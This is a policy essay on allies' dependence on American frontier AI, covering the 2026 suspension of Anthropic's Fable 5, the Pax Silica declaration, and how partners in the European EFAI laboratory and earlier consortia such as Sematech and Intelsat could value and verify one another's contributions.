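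The declaration defines sensitive technology as technology that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage over the participants if they stole or acquired it, or whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could endanger the participants' security. An American decision to stop supplying an ally is neither a theft nor an unauthorised transfer. The declaration therefore does not protect members against hold-up by another member, and Washington could cite the shared duty to protect sensitive technology as a reason for restricting access.

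Israeli officials were more enthusiastic. Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, said real technological sovereignty comes from "Collaborative Sovereignty" and deep alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The Al Bayan columnist expects the participants to negotiate next over which technologies deserve protection and how equipment, knowledge and capital may move between them. Those negotiations could produce the guarantees the declaration lacks. For now, signing requires very little of a government, and its exposure to hold-up comes from separate investments such as the Abu Dhabi campus.

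### The order to suspend Fable 5

In June 2026 America's partners saw how quickly access could end. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 had safeguards that diverted questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by switching both models off for everyone, and explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

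Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

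The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lawyers disagreed about whether the move was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, because the rules control the "release" of technology and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. The department could answer that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's replies, a method called distillation. But the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program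 as an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it.

The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it applied the order to all foreigners. The legal basis matters to allies because it determines who can stop such an order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau responsible, said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which do review export licences, S&P Global reported. American diplomats could therefore promise partners trusted access through Pax Silica, and another department could withdraw it without their agreement.

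The department eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 for named organisations on 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, almost three weeks after the order. In return, Lutnick wrote, the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI had also limited access at the government's request, first releasing its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to selected partners that the administration had approved.

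The order probably did more harm by leading people to expect further interruptions than through the interruption itself. The direct harm abroad was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Suppose a foreign company values a year's use of Fable 5 at 100 and a year's use of the next-best model at 80. If it loses Fable 5 for 19 days, it loses about 1, plus the trouble of switching. But if it now expects to lose access for half of every year, its expected annual loss is 10, and it may reasonably build its products on something else.

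Allies also could not easily tell whether Washington had acted on a serious security finding or was continuing a quarrel with Anthropic. The two had quarrelled earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kessler said officials had evaluated the risks for themselves, while Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later.

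### Alarm in Europe and a signature on Pax Silica

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collected politicians' first responses, and the Armenian site Mitk published a similar collection. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call and warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model until a foreign government switched it off. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, thought the cut-off was not a mistake but bound to happen with technologies that shape war.

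European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Yet on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

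The Commission may have thought that signing would give it more influence over such decisions, and it gave up little by doing so. It signed an American-led arrangement despite having lost access, which fits Lieshout's argument that a state compares a deal with its alternatives. The EU had no frontier model of its own to use instead. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, told the Science Media Center that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation.

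European companies seem to make a similar calculation. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the researcher Francesca Musiani says many still use American models and cloud services because these perform better and reach the market sooner. The article's examples are weaker evidence of how companies reacted to the order, because Thales and Telefónica signed their agreements with Google Cloud in May, before it was issued. The agreements show what the two companies preferred when a sudden cut-off still seemed unlikely.

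### Power over partners and reasons for restraint

On one reading of these cases, partners' dependence lets the United States change the terms once they have invested. On another, partners stay because American AI is worth more to them than any alternative, and the United States refrains from changing the terms because it depends on its partners too.

The first half of the second reading is hard to distinguish from the first reading. In the campus example, the partner is 75 better off with access than without it. That gain is why the partner stays, and it is also the most the United States could extract from it. A partner's decision to remain is therefore weak evidence of whether it trusts the leader or thinks the terms are fair.

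Mutual dependence is a better argument for restraint. American AI companies need machines and materials from Pax Silica's members and other allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* (2026). The UAE would also control the land and electricity that American companies' expensive servers in Abu Dhabi depend on.

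Raising the price could also damage the United States' reputation. In the campus example, an increase from 15 to 50 earns it another 35. If other governments noticed and held back investments worth more than 35 to the United States, it would do better to keep the original terms.

Mutual dependence did not prevent the June order. Lutnick was weighing a national security risk, and an official who fears that Chinese military intelligence will use a model may accept some commercial damage to stop it. The allies' leverage is also harder to use. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, it would hurt one of its own most important companies, and the effects on American AI would take months to appear, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

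There is also no good evidence that pressure from allies got the order lifted. Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the reversal to Anthropic reassuring officials about its safeguards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. European complaints may have helped, but the negotiations that mattered seem to have been between Anthropic and the US government.

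The June order was not hold-up in the strict sense, because the United States asked foreign users for nothing in exchange for restoring their access. The Emirati licences look more like hold-up, since officials linked them to investment. But the UAE had promised that investment in the original deal, so the link may only have enforced agreed terms. Neither case proves that the United States has exploited a partner's sunk costs. Together they give partners good reason to think a loss of access is more likely than before, but much weaker reason to think the United States would demand more to restore it.

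Some Europeans want to use mutual dependence more deliberately. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, proposes a coalition of middle powers that would bargain together, using Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips and Norwegian energy as leverage. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* offers some support for this, arguing that the lack of a cohesive European policy on semiconductors weakens Europe's bargaining power. Dada also proposes making Europe the best place for American companies to build data centres, in return for firm agreements on access to frontier models. By her figures, Europe has only 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and America has more than 75 per cent. Other Europeans would rather build a frontier model of their own.

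Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who doubts that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5, likewise recommends contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible threats over trade. Such contracts would need to bind the American government as well as the company. Even if Anthropic had promised a European hospital ten years of uninterrupted access, it would still have had to obey the June order. A useful agreement might require Washington to give notice before it stops access, or to let existing users continue while officials investigate. Without such terms, a European country that hosted a large American data centre would take much the same risk as the UAE.

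### AUKUS and the limits of an exemption

Partners might hope that a close military alliance would make access more secure. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. Its first part concerns nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers advanced military technologies, including AI.

Pillar II includes some joint development. In April 2023 the three countries jointly tested a group of drones and ground vehicles at Upavon in England. The vehicles used AI to find and track military targets, and the teams exchanged models and retrained them while the aircraft were flying. These specialised models were far smaller than a frontier system, but each country let its partners work with them directly.

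In September 2024 the State Department began exempting many defence exports among the three countries from its licensing rules, provided that both sender and recipient were approved users. Technologies on an exclusion list still need a licence. The exemption saves engineers time and paperwork, but it does not oblige a company or ministry to share anything. The partners had already exchanged AI models at Upavon more than a year before the exemption took effect. There is little public evidence that it has led them to share AI they had previously withheld, rather than to share the same things faster.

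It also did not keep Fable 5 available. The Commerce Department's order came under different export rules from the State Department's, so it covered all foreign nationals, including British and Australian ones. A British engineer could be cleared to work on a shared targeting model and still lose access to the commercial model she used to write its software.

### China's alternative

In July 2025 China offered governments an alternative when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules for AI and help developing countries build their AI capabilities. Members might get training, technical help and some say over common rules. But the proposal included no plan for them to train a frontier system together, so they would still depend on Chinese developers for access to those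 developers' best models.

Chinese companies have released the weights of many models, and a government that downloads a copy can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides. A sudden cut-off is therefore less of a danger than with an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. Access to the next version is less certain. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights.

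A Chinese alternative could still improve a partner's terms with Washington, as the second supplier does in the campus example. But G42 had to give up Chinese equipment to become an acceptable partner for American companies. If the United States makes a similar demand of other partners, they will have lost some of their protection against hold-up by the time construction begins.

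## A seven-country AI laboratory and the valuing of contributions

On 2 December 2026 in Paris, seven governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese AI announced a plan to build their own. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg will combine public compute with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a communiqué from the French presidency. They call the plan the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI.

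EFAI's founders have yet to set up the laboratory and choose its director, so it provides no evidence on whether seven states can do AI research together without quarrelling. But the partners already face the problem of how to value their contributions, because much of what they plan to provide is processor time and engineers' help. Governments building fighter jets could partly avoid this problem by paying in money.

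### What the partners have announced

The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which at least three EU members can run a digital project together. The consortium will pool the states' compute and own shares in a non-profit European company, which will run the laboratory, hire the researchers, choose projects and divide the compute among those projects. Other states may join the consortium later, according to a detailed account of the communiqué by Libnanews, a Lebanese news site.

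The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, in money, compute time and engineering support. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes more than €800 million to these two companies alone, whereas Libnanews gives the figure for the private partners as a group. The seven states are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years.

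The laboratory is meant for research that costs too much for a university team and is too far from the market for most investors. Its planned subjects include new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research, and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action. An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public compute. The founders plan to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

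News reports differ on what the laboratory is for. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a way to work on frontier models and rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes it as a collaboration to foster new European startups. One laboratory could do both, but a government that expected a rival to the best American models would be disappointed by a few successful startups. The announced resources also look small for a frontier system. The private pledge is €160 million a year, while the Centre for Future Generations, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, wrote that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training from 2027.

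Libnanews reports that the communiqué leaves several matters open. The table adds a reason why each could cause distrust.

| What is unsettled | Why a partner might care |
|---|---|
| How many GPU hours each state will provide, and at which sites | It cannot tell whether the others are giving a comparable amount |
| What each company will contribute, and how much of it in money | The laboratory cannot pay salaries with donated processor time |
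| The licences for results, models and model weights | Outsiders may be able to use everything the members paid for |
| The director and the first research programmes | The early projects may suit one partner's companies best |

The founders want open science but also hope that researchers will start companies to exploit some results. These aims conflict if a new company wants exclusive rights to a method that seven states paid for. Under a fully open licence, an American competitor could use the method too.

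### What an hour of compute is worth

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 processors running without pause. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has 11,912 AMD MI250X processors, which could supply about 104 million hours a year if they never stopped. But each processor contains two chips that software treats as separate GPUs. Counted that way, LUMI could supply 209 million hours a year, so a pledge of 100 million GPU hours a year could mean nearly all of LUMI's capacity or less than half of it.

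An hour of computing time is also worth more on a newer machine. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI work when it opens in the second half of 2027, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Even among new chips, the ranking depends on the task. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*, compares the MI430X chips that LUMI-AI will use with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The AMD chip is up to 8.7 times as fast at 64-bit precision, which many scientific simulations need. The Nvidia chip is about 5.4 times as fast at 4-bit precision, which is useful for running finished AI models. These are peak speeds, and developers usually train large models at precisions in between, so neither ratio is the right rate for converting training hours on one chip into hours on the other.

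The number of processors that can work as one machine also matters. Suppose a training run needs 10 million GPU hours. One state offers 10,000 connected processors for 1,000 hours, and another offers 1,142 for a year. Both offers provide enough GPU hours, but the first would give the laboratory a model in about six weeks. The second would take a year, if the model fits on the smaller machine at all, and by then competitors may have released something better.

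Researchers can sometimes train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, processors exchange results after every step, which is slow over long distances. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) describes a method that lets groups of processors work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In tests with eight groups, the method matched the performance of ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. Such methods make scattered machines more useful, but the models tested were very small compared with frontier models, and the partners would still have to coordinate the machines' schedules and software.

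Other European programmes measure compute differently. The EUROPA consortium, which won an EU competition in June 2026 to build a large open language model, was promised up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. A share of capacity becomes more valuable when the owners add better machines, unlike a fixed number of hours on an ageing machine. The EU sets the minimum size of its planned "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) by how many of the most advanced processors they have relative to Europe's most powerful existing AI factory (ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*).

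EFAI's partners could avoid some arguments by running the same training job on every machine they offer and giving credit for the work completed. The job would have to resemble the laboratory's real research, because a test built around simulation would favour different partners' machines from one built around language models.

### Honest pledges that fall short

A partner can overstate its contribution without lying. In the invented example below, state A pledges twice as many computing hours as state B, but on older chips that do half as much work per hour. A's machine also sits idle longer between jobs.

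| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours pledged | 20 million | 10 million |
| After 10% is lost to maintenance and faults | 18 million | 9 million |
| After idle gaps between jobs (20% for A, 10% for B) | 14.4 million | 8.1 million |
| Equivalent hours on B's newer chips | 7.2 million | 8.1 million |

States A and B each believe that they give more than the other. A can prove from the agreement that it gives twice as much, and B can prove its claim from the results. If the agreement divides the laboratory's compute according to pledged hours, B will feel cheated even though nobody has broken a promise.

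The reported value of a company's pledge depends on the price used to calculate it. Suppose AMD offers 100 million hours of processor time that it would normally rent out at €3 an hour. Each hour costs AMD €1 to provide, and the laboratory could rent equivalent time elsewhere for €2. AMD can honestly report a contribution of €300 million, although it gave up only €100 million and saved the laboratory €200 million. Engineering help is harder to price, because a week of an expert's time might rescue a failing training run or produce a report that the laboratory never uses.

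The companies may also gain from the laboratory in ways that do not appear in its accounts. If EFAI's researchers write their software for AMD chips, other users may find those chips more attractive. Schwarz Digits is competing for one of the EU's gigafactories, according to WNOZ's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*, and experience with the laboratory might make it a better candidate for later contracts. Such private benefits are a normal reason for a company to join, but another partner may want to subtract them from the company's own estimate of its contribution.

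EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, will own LUMI-AI and pay half of its €387.8 million cost. A six-country consortium will pay the other half, and of its members, only Finland and Poland are EFAI founders (IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026)). If Finland offered EFAI hours on LUMI-AI, the EFAI partners would have to decide whether to credit Finland for time that Danish, Czech, Estonian and Norwegian taxpayers had helped to buy.

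Computing time at AI gigafactories would raise a similar question. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 states that have agreed to buy this time jointly. They include five of EFAI's founders, but not the Netherlands or Luxembourg. Those two might have to contribute more of something else, which the partners would also need to value.

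### Effort that nobody can measure

Even a perfect price for GPU hours would not reflect how much effort each partner makes. A state can supply every hour it promised but give the laboratory's jobs the lowest priority, and a company can lend ten engineers but keep its best ones.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Bengt Holmström, 1982) explains why partners hold back effort. Suppose two partners choose efforts *e₁* and *e₂*, their joint output is *e₁* + *e₂*, and an effort of *e* costs a partner *e*²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, but its cost rises with the effort already made. The pair does best when each partner chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2 and total cost is 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

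If the two partners split the output equally, each bears the whole cost of its own effort but receives only half of what that effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Output is then 1, total cost is 0.25 and the surplus is 0.75. If the shares are 70 and 30 per cent, the efforts are 0.7 and 0.3. Output is still 1, but the cost rises to 0.29 and the surplus falls to 0.71, because the partner with the larger share does extra work that the other could have done at lower cost.

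An unequal split can be better when the partners are unequal. If one partner's effort produces twice as much per unit as the other's, the best split gives that partner 80 per cent of the output. As with the unequal endowments in Hauser and colleagues' study, the right split is hard to find unless the partners know how productive each of them is.

Holmström proved that no way of sharing the output can fix the problem entirely. His theorem applies when four conditions hold:

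- The partners see only the joint output and cannot observe one another's effort.
- They divide all of the output among themselves, no more and no less.
- Effort can vary smoothly, and each partner's effort raises both the output and that partner's own cost.
- Each partner chooses its effort in its own interest, taking the others' efforts as given.

Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no partner wants to depart. In the simplest case, where shares change smoothly with output, a partner chooses the efficient effort only if it receives the full value of the last unit it produces. To give two partners that incentive, the rule would have to distribute two units for every extra unit of output, but there is only one to divide.

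The loss grows with the number of partners. In the same example, seven partners with equal shares each make an effort of 1/7 and together achieve about 27 per cent of the best possible surplus, compared with 75 per cent for two.

AI research differs from the example because each partner can have its own copy of a model instead of dividing it. If the two partners in the example can both use the whole output, each makes an effort of 1. But output is now worth twice as much to the pair, so the effort that would be best for them jointly rises to 2 each, and they still achieve only 75 per cent of the possible surplus. Copying makes all partners better off, but they still have a reason to let others do the work.

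Each of Holmström's conditions suggests a remedy. Partners can observe more of each other's effort, for example by placing staff in each other's teams. They can also work together for long enough that a partner caught slacking would lose future cooperation. Holmström's own remedy was to have an outsider take the output if it falls short of a target. Suppose two partners each get 1 if their total output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one makes an effort of 1, the other comes out 0.5 ahead by doing the same, but receives nothing for doing slightly less.

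The rule is harsh and not very credible. Partners who reached 1.9 would want to abandon it, and it would punish bad luck as severely as laziness. If each partner expects the other to do nothing, neither will find it worthwhile to reach 2 alone, so both will do nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, added that the outsider might profit by bribing a partner to fail. In the example, if one partner makes no effort, the outsider collects 1, so it could pay that partner 0.6 to give up a gain of 0.5. The European Commission would be unlikely to offer a bribe, but it wants EFAI to succeed, so partners might not believe its threat to withdraw EU compute after a missed target.

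### How Sematech found something to share

American chip makers faced many of these problems in a consortium called Sematech. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The US government contributed $100 million a year, and the members together paid a similar amount.

Each member owed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The rule was easy to check, but companies could owe different shares of their sales. One with sales of $3 billion paid the maximum, which was 0.5 per cent of its sales, while one with sales of $50 million would have paid the minimum, or 2 per cent.

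SEMATECH found it harder to collect know-how from its members than dues. Members originally planned to develop better manufacturing processes together, but each company's process was part of its advantage over the others, and several were reluctant to reveal theirs. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes how the consortium turned instead to the American companies that made chip-manufacturing equipment. Members could all benefit from better machines without telling one another how they used them.

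The new agenda did not suit every member. LSI Logic and Micron, which had objected to the emphasis on equipment suppliers, left in 1992, and Harris followed about a year later. A company that had joined to learn about processes had reason to feel that it was now paying for a different programme, even if the new one was useful to most members. Some companies outside the consortium also complained, because members at first had earlier access to equipment developed partly with public money.

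Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated how membership in Sematech affected companies' own research spending. Members' total spending should have risen if membership committed them to more research of the kind that benefits the whole industry, and fallen if it let them share research that each would otherwise have done separately. Comparing members with other American chip companies before and after Sematech began, they found that Sematech reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year.

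Irwin and Klenow took this as support for sharing. The companies may have got the same research for less money by no longer repeating one another's work. Lower spending is not enough to confirm this, because the partners in Holmström's model also cut their effort when they share results. The comparison was also imperfect, since companies chose whether to join and most of the largest did.

Sematech's change of agenda is better evidence about trust. Its members had rules, dues and a common foreign competitor, yet several still would not share the knowledge they competed with. The consortium lasted because it found work that did not require sharing that knowledge. EFAI may have an easier start, because companies have less to protect when research is many years from a product. If the laboratory succeeds and its results come closer to the market, the companies will have more reason to withhold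 what they know.

### Rewarding partners for what they add

Computer scientists have tried to use formulas to reward contributions to joint AI projects. Most of these formulas start from the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the partners joined a project one at a time, each would add some amount on joining. A partner's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

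Suppose that, working alone, partner A could train a model worth 40, B one worth 20, and C nothing useful. A and B together could train one worth 70, A and C one worth 50, B and C one worth 30, and all three one worth 100. C adds 30 if it joins last, 10 if it joins second, and nothing if it joins first. Its average contribution over the six possible orders is 13.3. The averages for A and B are 53.3 and 33.3, and the three averages add up to 100.

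*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding partners with models of different quality instead of money. The partner with the highest Shapley value gets the best model. Each partner's reward is the value of that model multiplied by (the partner's Shapley value ÷ the highest Shapley value) to the power ρ. The system adds noise to the data used to train the other partners' models so that each model has the value set by this formula. Rewards are proportional to contribution, as measured by Shapley value, when ρ is 1, and everyone gets the best model when ρ is 0.

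| Partner | Value of model if it works alone | Shapley value | Reward if ρ = 1 | Reward if ρ = 0.5 | Reward if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 79.1 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 13.3 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

All three do better than they would alone, whatever the value of ρ, so each has a reason to join if it cares only about its own model. Suppose C instead subtracts half of A's lead from the value of its own reward, as the weaker partner did in the first worked example. With ρ at 1, C values its reward at 25 − 37.5 = −12.5 and refuses to join. With ρ at 0.5, it values the reward at 25 and accepts. A reward that matches contributions more exactly can therefore drive away a partner that worries about relative gains, especially if the model has military uses.

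The formula also requires information that a large programme would not have. Seven partners can form 127 possible groups, and an exact calculation needs the value of the model that each group would have trained. No programme would pay for the other 126 training runs just to divide credit. Researchers can estimate the values from smaller models or a sample of groups, but a partner that is given little credit can dispute the estimate.

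Sim and colleagues value data by information gain, roughly how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. They tested the scheme on small prediction problems, such as estimating house prices. Information gain can be high even if the data are wrong, so a partner might be rewarded for inventing examples. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, also showed that a seller can raise its Shapley payment by submitting copies of its data under other names. The seven governments could hardly take part under extra names, but a company with several subsidiaries might do something similar.

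If EFAI published its weights, it could not reward partners with models of different quality, because every partner could download the best one. It could still reward contributors with more compute for their projects, or a larger say in what the laboratory studies next. A rough version of the Shapley idea might be enough to set these rewards. Partners could estimate what the laboratory would have been unable to do last year without each contribution.

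### Checking that a partner did the work

Before partners can give credit for computation, they need to know that it took place. This should be fairly easy to check for most of EFAI's compute. If the laboratory's researchers run their own jobs on a Finnish or Italian supercomputer, they will see when the jobs start, how fast they run and what comes out. Checking is harder when a partner trains part of a model on its own machines, perhaps because it cannot legally export the data, and sends back only the result. That partner could save money by skipping some of the training or using less precise arithmetic.

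*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whoever trains a model should save copies of it along the way, with a record of the data used between one copy and the next. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. If a partner has faked 10 per cent of the intervals and the checker repeats 20 chosen at random, the checker has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 1 per cent are fake, the chance is 18 per cent, but the partner has also saved much less by cheating. With 1,000 intervals of equal length, the check takes 2 per cent of the original computation.

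The comparison is the weak point, because two computers can get slightly different results from the same training even when no one cheats. Different chips round numbers and order their calculations differently. The checker must therefore allow some difference, and a cheat may be able to fake results that fall within it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, demonstrated such weaknesses.

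Later researchers have tried to make the results match exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer calculate at higher precision than needed and record how it rounded the numbers. A checker with a different type of Nvidia GPU can then reproduce the training exactly. The researchers showed this for an image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model, both far smaller than frontier models.

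Exact results also reduce the computation needed to settle disputes. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), two parties run the same training program. If their answers differ, a referee searches for the first step at which they disagree and repeats only a small part of it. Each comparison halves the range, so the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find one step among a million. The method finds the right answer as long as at least one party is honest, but somebody has to pay for the second run.

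These checks would suit partners who have agreed to share records, but would be much harder to impose on a rival state that hides its data centres. They also cover only part of what a partner contributes. A perfect check can prove that a company ran a training program exactly as written, but not whether the company knew of a better one.

### How OpenEuroLLM divides the work

Partners can reduce the need for checks by dividing the work into pieces that others can judge. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, has practised this more than EFAI. It began in February 2025 with 20 companies, universities and supercomputing centres and a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million came from the EU. Its compute comes separately through EuroHPC. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and Peter Sarlin of Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD bought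 in 2024, co-leads it.

Partners can easily divide much of the early work on a language model. One group can clean Finnish text while another writes tests in Spanish, and each can judge the other's results without knowing how many hours the work took. In Holmström's terms, the partners can see more than the joint output, so slacking is easier to notice. Open licences also help, because no partner can lock the others out of the finished model.

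Training the main model is harder to divide. If the partners' budget limits them to a fixed amount of text, more Polish means less Italian or Greek. A model may learn facts in one language and use them in another, but the mixture of text still affects which country's citizens it serves best. A partner might do its share of the work and still benefit less than the others because of the mixture the group chooses.

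In a 2025 interview with TechCrunch, Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that a consortium of more than 20 organisations could be as focused as a private AI company. She said Europe's recent successes came from small teams that owned what they were building. She runs such a company, so she had some interest in saying this, but Holmström's theory supports her concern. A partner who gets a twentieth of the credit has much less reason to rescue a failing project than a founder whose company depends on it.

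EUROPA, the consortium that won the EU's compute award, can be roughly compared with OpenEuroLLM. Both must cover all 24 official EU languages, but EUROPA has a clear leader, the Italian company Domyn, and has committed to building one model with 400 billion parameters. If it delivers a much better model than OpenEuroLLM does, that would be some evidence for giving one partner control, though the projects also differ in funding and compute.

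EFAI's founders plan to hire researchers into a single laboratory, which should avoid many of the handovers between organisations that OpenEuroLLM has to manage. They will still depend on outside companies, which can be sold. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, acquired the German developer Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to aicentral, little more than a year after Aleph Alpha joined OpenEuroLLM as a partner. The founders could decide in advance whether a company's new owner may keep its seat, its access to unpublished work and the engineers it has lent.

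## Intelsat and the plans for a shared frontier laboratory

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s, and some people who want allies to build a frontier AI system together have taken it as a model. The United States at first held a majority of Intelsat's votes. It later gave up that majority, and the organisation lasted in that form until its privatisation in 2001. EFAI's founders have yet to agree on how to value one another's contributions. Intelsat's members had an easier task because they could count telephone calls.

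### Intelsat's American majority

The United States could have built the network alone. It had a large lead in communications satellites, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought. Comsat, the private company that Congress set up in 1962 to create the network, raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. But the government wanted to impress developing countries and keep them away from Soviet influence, and imposing a network on them would have defeated that purpose. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated together for the best deal they could get.

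The founding agreement of August 1964 listed 19 countries, each with a share that set both its votes and its part of the estimated $200 million cost. America's share was 61 per cent, or $122 million, and Britain's was 8.4 per cent, or $16.8 million. France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each, and the Vatican had 0.05 per cent.

Intelsat's governing committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes, so the American member could decide them alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, budgets and charges, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5 extra votes were enough on some of these matters. New members could never hold more than 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share above 50 per cent. Forethought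 reports that, in practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

Comsat was both the American member and the manager of the whole system. It drew up the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose the contractors, so other members could reasonably suspect it of favouring American companies. The treaty placed some checks on Comsat, recorded in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, and Comsat could not set its own management fee without 12.5 votes from others. Members could also inspect the accounts behind any cost charged to the group and nominate technicians to help assess designs.

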